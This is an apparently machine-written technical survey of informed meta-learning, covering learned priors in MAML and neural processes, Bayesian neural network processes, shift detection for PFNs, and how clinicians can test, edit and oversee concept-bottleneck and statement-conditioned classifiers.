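Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, question whether "prior" is the right word for what a network gains from meta-training. They studied formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One language contains a, aa, aaa and so on, and another contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. McCoy and Griffiths had used MAML to find starting weights that let a network learn such languages from a few strings, and concluded that the network had absorbed a prior for simple rules because simple languages had been more common in its training.

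If meta-training helps by giving a network a preference for simple languages, a network trained mostly on complicated ones should acquire the opposite preference and learn worse. Goodale and colleagues tested this by generating 5,000 languages and grading each by the number of bits needed to write down its grammar. They trained some networks mostly on the simpler languages and others mostly on the more complicated ones. Both groups learned new languages much better than networks without meta-training, with no clear difference between the two groups. The test was not extreme, because complexity has no upper limit and the second group's languages were really of medium complexity.

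The next experiment is harder to reconcile with a learned prior. Each network meta-trained on a single language, with the symbols randomly reassigned between batches. A prior that matched this training distribution would put all its probability on one rule and be useless for any other. Yet networks trained only on a language such as abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc did at least as well on other languages as networks trained on 5,000 languages. Training on languages that need no counting or memory, such as a, aa, aaa, gave little or no benefit.

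Goodale and colleagues argue that meta-training had built a counter, a unit whose value goes up with every a and down with every b, and that the networks reused it for new languages. These networks were LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time and can learn to count. GRUs, a similar type that earlier work had found unable to count, gained nothing from the same meta-training. This fits their explanation well, but they did not look inside the networks for a counter.

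The result only partly applies to informed meta-learning. MAML trains a network to adapt quickly, which doesn't require it to copy the distribution of its training tasks. A neural process or PFN scores best when its predictions match the Bayesian ones for that distribution, so its training gives more encouragement to behave as if it had learned the distribution. A defender of priors could also describe the counter as a prior in favour of rules that involve counting. Goodale and colleagues accept an earlier proof that MAML learns a prior of some kind, but argue that this prior depends on the architecture and need not resemble the training tasks or be interpretable.

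When a model fails to produce some kind of curve, an expert needs to know whether it gives that curve a low probability or cannot produce it at all. Suppose an INP's samples always have one temperature peak, even when the forecast describes a warm morning, a cold noon and a warm evening. If the model only gives two peaks a low probability, a few temperature readings should make them appear in the samples. If it never learned to draw a second peak, no statement or number of readings will help. The curves sampled from the informed prior could look the same in both cases.

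### Whether a description of behaviour is enough

For someone who only wants a good forecast, "the model has this prior" may be a useful summary however the INP computes its predictions, if its curves look like draws from a sensible prior and its predictions change with data roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. Hülskamp and colleagues' comparison supports this view for PFNs, at least on inputs like those in training.

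Such a summary can hold beyond the training conditions. In *Uncertainty in Neural Processes*, Naderiparizi, Chiu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to complete an image from some of its pixels. The spread of the distribution over z shrank as the number of pixels increased, as it would for a Bayesian learner, and it kept shrinking when the networks were given more pixels than they ever saw in training. The architecture doesn't require this. The network may have relied partly on a simple rule that more pixels mean less uncertainty, since a separate classifier could work out the number of pixels from the pooled context vector. But carefully chosen pixels reduced the uncertainty much faster than random ones, so the network also responded to how informative the pixels were.

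An unusual context set can still make a neural process behave differently from an exact learner. Suppose a forecaster expects a noon temperature of 10 °C with a standard deviation of 5, and a thermometer with an error of 1 °C reads 4 °C. An exact learner's standard deviation falls to 0.98 after one reading and to 0.45 after five independent readings of 4 °C at noon. A neural process that averages its context vectors gives the same answer after one reading as after five, because the average of five identical vectors is that vector. Max pooling, which Naderiparizi and colleagues recommend, has the same property. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe their pooling as a sum, so repeated readings would at least change the INP's output, though not necessarily by the right amount. The problem would go unnoticed on ordinary days, when readings are taken at different times.

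The correlated slopes and frequencies in the earlier test are a more serious case. On tasks like those in training, a model that has learned only what b means would produce much the same curves as one that also uses b to infer the slope. The curves differ clearly only when the correlation disappears, and by then a summary based on the earlier tasks is wrong. A description of behaviour is reliable for the conditions in which someone has checked it. An expert can check the case at hand by sampling curves for the actual statement, with and without the actual readings, but good curves for one statement are only weak evidence about the next.

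### Explicit priors over network weights

Some designs separate the prior from the part of the model that does the updating. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) presents the Bayesian neural network process (BNNP). Its prior is a Gaussian distribution over a neural network's weights, with a mean and a covariance matrix for the weights leading into each unit. Each draw gives a complete set of weights, and so one function. Meta-training adjusts the means and covariances until the sampled functions resemble those in the training tasks.

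When data arrive, additional networks convert each reading into artificial targets for the hidden layers and give each target its own noise level. The BNNP then updates the Gaussian for one layer at a time with the standard formula for Bayesian linear regression. The posterior is still approximate because a learned network produces the targets. But the prior has its own parameters, whereas an INP uses the same weights to produce both prior and posterior.

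This separation lets people inspect the learned prior and reuse it, which an INP does not allow. Rochussen and Fortuin sampled functions from priors that the BNNP had learned from sawtooth waves, step functions and simulated heart signals, and found them almost indistinguishable from the real ones. They could also use a learned prior with other inference methods, including a form of MCMC. The learned priors nearly always gave better predictions than the standard prior for neural networks, but the methods still differed considerably under the same prior. An engineer who gets a bad prediction can therefore find out whether the prior or the update caused it, which the INP's comparison with exact regression could only suggest.

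An engineer can also hold part of the prior fixed. In one experiment, the BNNP learned to predict the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from data on males and females, and was then tested on infants. With only two training tasks, a fully learned prior overfitted. The best version learned 80% of the prior and kept the rest at standard values. In a similar experiment on blood cells, with ten training tasks, the best version learned 50%.

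None of this makes the prior readable. Rochussen and Fortuin say that network weights "lack interpretability", and the fixed part of their prior is a set of layers chosen by their position in the network, not by what they represent. The probability of a set of weights also isn't the probability of a function, because many sets of weights produce the same function. For example, the units in a network with one hidden layer of 16 units can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways without changing any prediction.

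The BNNP also doesn't take statements from an expert. Another network could be trained to turn K into the means and covariances, and anyone could then print the exact prior for "cold front at noon". But they would still have to sample curves, as they do with an INP, to find out what that prior implied about the temperature at one o'clock. By contrast, the prior on night waking in the infection study was readable because it described the effect of something a nurse already had a name for.

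## What an overseer can check and change

An informed meta-learner has no parameters with a named meaning that a nurse could question, so its overseers have to test it by changing its inputs and comparing the predictions.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggested, but did not build, a rare-disease classifier that makes a useful test case. After training on common diseases, the model receives a clinician's written account of a rare disease and ten labelled patients, five of whom have the disease. A function in this task is a rule that turns a patient's findings into a probability of disease. Suppose the clinician writes that most patients have a low platelet count, joint pain is common and fever is rare. The clinician can run five checks without seeing the weights, and the developer can run a sixth.

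### Six checks on one classifier

The clinician can first remove the ten patients and have the model make predictions from the statement alone, for invented patients who differ in only one finding. If the predicted probability doesn't rise as the platelet count falls, the model has ignored or misread that fact. But twenty yes-or-no findings allow more than a million combinations, and an error may affect a finding the clinician didn't think to vary. If low platelets went with old age among the common diseases, the model may also raise the probability for older patients, much as the INP inferred a slope from a frequency. Because this check leaves out the ten patients, it also can't show whether the model combines them well with the statement.

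The clinician can also restore the patient data and withhold the statement, provided that training included blank statements. If the predictions stay the same, either the model ignored the statement or the patient data were enough to produce the same predictions without it. If they change, the statement had an effect, but a different text might have had the same effect. For a stricter test, the clinician can replace the statement with an equally well-written account of a different disease. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a similar control for an image classifier in which users can adjust the scores of named features. Raising the scores of features that were present in an image improved its classification. The control raised the same number of scores but shuffled the names, and the comparison indicated that the benefit depended on the names matching the scores.

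Changing one fact is more precise. If the clinician replaces "fever is rare" with "fever is common", the effect of fever should change and the effect of age should not. If the effect of age also changes, the model has associated the fact with something the clinician didn't write. Changing one fact is the best of the six checks for detecting unwanted associations, but only if the clinician looks at findings that the edit shouldn't affect. The edited statement may also describe a disease unlike any in training, so an odd response doesn't prove that the model misread the original.

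*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a model that classifies images from a text caption. For the 20 classes the model most often got wrong, the researchers added one typical feature of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on photographs of flowers. This shows that the classifier uses the text, but the researchers used the correct answer to choose each feature, so the gain doesn't show how much a person who doesn't know the answer could improve accuracy.

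The clinician can also paraphrase the statement and compare the predictions. If one patient's predicted probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 across five wordings of the same facts, the model is responding to differences that have no medical meaning. Stable predictions are only weak evidence that the model interprets the statement correctly, because it can misread every version in the same way. When Zou and Liu paraphrased their requests to language models, the errors hardly changed.

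The clinician can test how strongly the model relies on the statement by giving it data from patients who contradict the statement. Suppose low platelets occur in either 90% or 10% of people with the disease, and the statement is that the figure is 90%. The learner's *trust* is the probability it assigns to the statement before it receives any patient data. By Bayes' theorem, each patient with confirmed disease and normal platelets divides the odds in favour of the statement by nine. A learner with a trust of 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1, so after two such patients it gives the statement less than even odds. With a trust of 0.999 this takes four patients, and with a trust of 1 it never happens. The test gives a rough estimate of the model's trust, but it can't show how much trust the model should have, because that depends on how often clinicians are wrong. The test also fails where no observation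 could contradict the statement, as with the direction of cause in the two-variable example.

A developer can check the model by comparing it with an uninformed baseline on held-out diseases. This reveals knowledge overfitting, but not misleading correlations found in both the training and held-out diseases. The result is also an average, so a model whose statements help on 18 of 20 held-out diseases may still fail on a rare one.

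### An alarm for unfamiliar patients

A classifier can also fail because new patients differ from the ones in its context set. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, an alarm meant to detect harmful shift, which is a change in the data that lowers a PFN's accuracy. CALD needs no diagnoses for the new patients.

1. The user sets aside some labelled patients from the original population as an anchor set.
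2. CALD takes a batch of new patients and records the PFN's predictions for them.
3. It retrains the last part of the network for 50 steps with two goals, which are to predict the anchor patients correctly and to contradict its own predictions for the new batch.
4. It records the remaining error on the anchor patients and restores the original network.
5. It compares this error with those from 50 practice runs on batches from the original population. If the error is lower than in about 95% of the practice runs, CALD raises the alarm.

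When the new patients resemble the anchor patients, the two goals conflict and the anchor error stays high. The error falls when the two groups are very different, because the network can then change its answers for one group without changing those for the other.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two PFNs on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. A verdict is correct if it is an alarm for a harmful shift or no alarm for a harmless one. The table shows six of the datasets.

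| Data | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct verdicts with TabPFN | Correct verdicts with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Tissue slides | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 2% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmissions | +2.3 | 8% | 0% |
| Adult incomes | +9.4 | 100% | 100% |

With the better PFN for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches for six of the seven harmful shifts, and it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time for four of the seven harmless ones. None of 15 other detectors achieved this balance, although four detected every shifted batch of heart patients. But a hospital would have to choose its PFN in advance, and on the tissue slides CALD's success rate was 19% or 100% depending on that choice. CALD nearly always raised a false alarm on the diabetes readmissions.

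The theory behind CALD is also limited. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor error falls on average under extreme shifts, but the theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they estimated it. They also prove that false alarms stay below about 7% when there is no shift and the user fixes the settings beforehand. That limit doesn't apply to the results in the table, because they chose one setting using data they knew to be shifted, though a fixed setting performed about as well on average.

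CALD would be of little use to the clinician treating the rare disease. Its tests used batches of 128 new cases, and the clinician has only ten patients. CALD also compares new patients with earlier patients in the same task, and it explicitly excludes changes in how findings relate to diagnoses. If the model has learned from common diseases that low platelets go with old age, CALD could miss the problem because the rare-disease patients may all come from one stable population.

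### What a false statement costs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that statements are true, and a model trained only on true statements learns to trust them fully. The example with two equally likely slopes shows what this costs when experts are sometimes wrong. Suppose the expert names the right slope with probability p, and the learner gives the named slope a probability of t, its trust. The learner's average loss is

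−p log t − (1 − p) log(1 − t)

The table gives this loss in nats for experts of different accuracy.

| Trust | Expert right 90% of the time | 80% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the expert) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.85 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 2.76 |

The loss is lowest when trust equals the expert's accuracy. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, a learner with a trust of 0.99 gets only part of the possible benefit, and one with a trust of 0.999 does about as well as if it ignored the expert. With less accurate experts, trust becomes harmful at much lower values.

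Training only on true statements pushes the model's trust in the expert towards 1, because the expert is always right and raising trust from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore improves the score by 0.009 nats. If one statement in ten is wrong when people use the model, the same increase lowers the score by 0.22 nats on average. A real INP may stop short of full trust because it represents statements imprecisely, but that is not a reliable safeguard.

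A developer could falsify a tenth of the training statements so that the model learned a trust of 0.9, but the errors would have to match those of real experts in both rate and kind. Textbook descriptions of common diseases contain few mistakes, but a specialist's account of a rare disease may be based on a handful of patients. A model that learned its trust from the textbooks would therefore trust the specialist too much.

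### Concept bottlenecks and fallible experts

The closest related work is on *concept bottleneck models*, the best-studied way for people to correct a model through something they can read. Such a model first predicts scores for concepts with human-readable names, such as "irregular margin" for a lump in an ultrasound image, and then predicts the diagnosis from those scores. A radiologist who disagrees with a score can overwrite it and get a new diagnosis. Editing a knowledge statement is similar, except that it applies to a whole task rather than one patient. In both cases, the person relies on a network to draw the right conclusions from the edit.

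*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) lets a model hand over any concept or the final answer to a person. The training data include the person's answers, right or wrong, so the model can learn for which inputs the person is more reliable than it is. An adjustable penalty applies each time the model hands over a decision. In a synthetic test with a person who was always right, the model made about 30% of the final predictions itself at a penalty of 0.05 and 83% at 0.15.

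They also simulated people who make mistakes, generating answers about bird photographs from the uncertainty that annotators had recorded. Asking about concepts then gave no advantage in identifying the species. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model asked about only five of 112 concepts, including parts of the bird hidden by grass, and some of the simulated answers were wrong.

This approach addresses the problem of full trust, but it is not a meta-learner. It chooses either the person's answer or its own, whereas a Bayesian learner would weigh the two against each other. It also needs a record of the person's past answers, which a specialist in a rare disease may not have.

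### When a true correction does harm

Most experiments on correcting concepts involve no people. Researchers replace wrong concept scores with the recorded true values and measure the change. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports such a test on cancer images, which measured how reliably the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Corrections raised this measure by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The test assumes that the clinician already knows which concept scores are wrong.

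Correcting only some of the wrong scores can make a prediction worse. Suppose a model predicts two scores and adds them. The true scores are 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0.7 and 0.3, so both scores are wrong but their sum is right. Correcting only the first raises the sum to 1.3, and correcting the second as well returns it to 1.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on bird photographs in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They trained models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. One training method aimed for good predictions once all 50 concepts were correct. It achieved this on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at some point. An extra penalty on harmful steps reduced that share to 51.4%. The harm was greater when the 50 concepts left out more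 of what distinguishes the species. Expert statements may carry the same risk, since they are nearly always incomplete.

The figure of 91.2% makes the problem look worse than it is, because any rise in the loss counted, however small. The largest rise for each set of concepts averaged only 0.0054 nats, or 0.0004 with the penalty. But these rises are averaged over all photographs, so the harm to a single prediction can be much larger.

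Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show that reducing harm is not enough, because a model can do less harm simply by responding less to corrections. Suppose half of all corrections lower the loss by 0.20 nats and the other half raise it by 0.05. Averaged over all corrections, the gain is 0.10 nats and the harm is 0.025. If the model's loss changed by half as much, both would halve, and a model that ignored corrections would have no harm and no gain.

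Their main test used three collections of breast ultrasound images with expert concept labels. They compared a model trained to minimise the average loss over possible corrections with one trained to minimise the worst-case loss, and gave both the same starting predictions. The worst-case model did less harm, but its gain fell by more than its harm did in all 21 comparisons. When both models had trained on one hospital's private images, the worst-case model's loss after correction was higher than the average-loss model's by 0.009 nats on that hospital's images and by 0.140 nats on a public collection.

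Lai and colleagues also found that the penalty Verghese and colleagues had proposed reduced harm for all 80 sets of bird concepts. But it increased the loss for all 80, almost entirely because the predictions were worse before any corrections. Corrections are less likely to hurt a model whose predictions are already worse. Similarly, an INP that barely responded to its statements would do well in any test that counted only the harm from false ones.

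### Information that the concept names don't reveal

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose there are four equally common species of bird, two of which have red wings. The true answer to "does it have red wings?" carries log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the species. If the model gives the four species scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the score identifies the species exactly and carries log 4, or 1.39 nats. A user who sees 0.8 for a red-winged bird may change it to 1, which is correct but removes the information that distinguished the two red-winged species.

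*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as any accuracy above the maximum achievable with the true concepts. In this example, the maximum is 50% with the true concept and 100% with the leaky score, so the leakage is 50 percentage points.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that useful models often need leakage, because lists of concepts are seldom complete. With only 22 concepts, a leaky model identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model trained to avoid leakage. The two models' concept scores were about equally accurate. The leaky model, which had also trained on corrected concepts, had higher accuracy overall under corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, about as many as two separately trained models without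 leakage (4.5).

This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts sensibly. But the model also had 500 unnamed inputs, which presumably account for much of the 26-point difference in accuracy, and someone reading the 22 scores learns nothing about those inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a model without leakage explains no more. This seems right as a defence of the leaky model, but it also means that an overseer should not treat the list of concepts as the whole reason for a prediction.

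Others see leakage as a defect. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) associates it with models that are harder to interpret and correct. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained to limit the information in their concept scores became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts. Verghese and colleagues proved that the two conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage do not rule out harmful corrections, even when one condition holds exactly and the other almost does.

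A low leakage score can be as misleading as a low harm score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more information about the label a model's predicted concepts contain than the true concepts do. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523, while another design scored 0.0017. The second model scored lower because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, not because its concepts were purer.

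With an INP, the unstated information enters at a different point, when the network processes the statement. A person writes the statement, so it contains nothing hidden, but the network adds whatever accompanied such statements in training. A clinician can't detect the addition by reading the statement, just as a user can't tell from the words "red wings" that a score of 0.8 also identifies a species.

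### Studies with experts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested how people use concept corrections. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, with a concept bottleneck model as a second opinion. The model was right about seven of the ten. Seven participants used sliders to change concept scores a total of 93 times, but only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who changed scores were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

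When participants didn't use the sliders to change any scores, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. When they did change scores, they agreed with its initial diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that people who didn't use the sliders trusted the model too much. But participants chose whether to use the sliders, and those who already doubted the model may have used them more.

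Overall, participants were right 78.3% of the time and agreed with the model's initial diagnosis 77.5% of the time. If they always chose between two diagnoses, these averages imply that they overruled roughly half of the model's mistakes and a tenth of its correct answers. No group worked without the model, so participants might have done equally well alone.

In a second study, 104 people without professional experience played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the concept scores improved their choice of moves, but changing the scores brought no statistically significant improvement. The clearest hint of a benefit came from players with a deliberately weakened model. Those who changed scores chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who could have but didn't. In most groups, people made the concept scores more accurate but not the model's final answer. Furby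 and colleagues suggest that the model and the participants relied on different concepts.

They also cite an experiment in which users edited something closer to a statement. A system recommended documents based on concepts that described each user's interests, and its accuracy improved by 20% to 47% when users edited those concepts. However, people are experts on their own interests and can recognise a poor recommendation immediately, whereas a clinician may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

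Experts have also helped to validate a medical imaging model's concepts. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), they evaluated the model's predictions and the effects of editing its concepts, using data from a separate group of patients. In *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI*, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) helped experts build their knowledge into the data for models of COVID-19 incidence and ship movements, and report that the models agreed more closely with expert reasoning.

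None of these studies tests oversight directly. In a direct test, researchers would give clinicians a model with known errors, let only some of them edit its statement, and count the errors each group caught and the correct predictions each group overruled. The evidence that experts can supervise a model through a written statement is therefore indirect, and the dermatology results give little reason to assume they would do it well without training.

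### What a log of statements can show

Even so, a written statement lets a hospital check and correct predictions in ways that an ordinary meta-learner does not. The hospital can store the statement with each prediction, along with the labelled patients, the model version and the random draws. If a diagnosis is wrong, a reviewer can rerun the case with the suspect sentence changed and see whether the prediction changes. If the sentence was false, the clinician can correct it for the next patient without retraining the model. A colleague who has never seen the model can also read the log and object to a sentence before anyone uses it.

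But the log records only what the clinician wrote, not how the model used it. Suppose the model misses the disease in a young patient with a fever, and the log contains the sentence "fever is rare". A reviewer who reads only the log may blame the sentence or its author, when the model had lowered the probability because of the patient's age. Rerunning the case with a different age would reveal this. Because the statement is so easy to read, people may think they understand the model and skip that step.

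Editing a statement affects more patients than editing a concept score, which changes only one patient's diagnosis. A new sentence about fever, for example, changes the prediction for every later patient with the disease. Before adopting it, the clinician should rerun all the earlier cases, because fixing one mistake may cause several others.

### Constraints built by hand

Some requirements are too important to depend on how a network responds to a sentence. Suppose a patient's predicted risk must never fall as a certain blood marker rises. An engineer can write the log-odds of disease as b + w × marker + other terms that don't involve the marker, and require w to be zero or more. The property then holds for every patient, including those unlike anyone in the data, and a colleague can confirm it from the formula.

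With an informed meta-learner, the clinician could write the requirement as a sentence and test on invented patients whether the model meets it. If 1,000 randomly chosen tests find no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). That limit applies only to patients like the invented ones.

The constraint forces the formula to have the property even if the property is false. If very low and very high values of the marker are both dangerous, the formula will be wrong at one end, however many patients contradict it. A hard constraint amounts to a trust of 1, so an engineer should use one only for facts that are certain or rules that must hold regardless of the data.

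Constraints also express much less than prose. A specialist may know that patients often seem well until the second week and then get worse quickly. To turn this into a constraint, someone would have to define "well" and "quickly", choose an equation and decide how many exceptions to allow. The specialist can give an informed meta-learner the sentence as written, though the meta-learner may not use it correctly.

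A developer can combine the two by building the rule about the marker into the model's final formula and letting the statement influence everything else. The model could still misinterpret the sentence about joint pain, but a higher marker value could never lower a patient's predicted risk.
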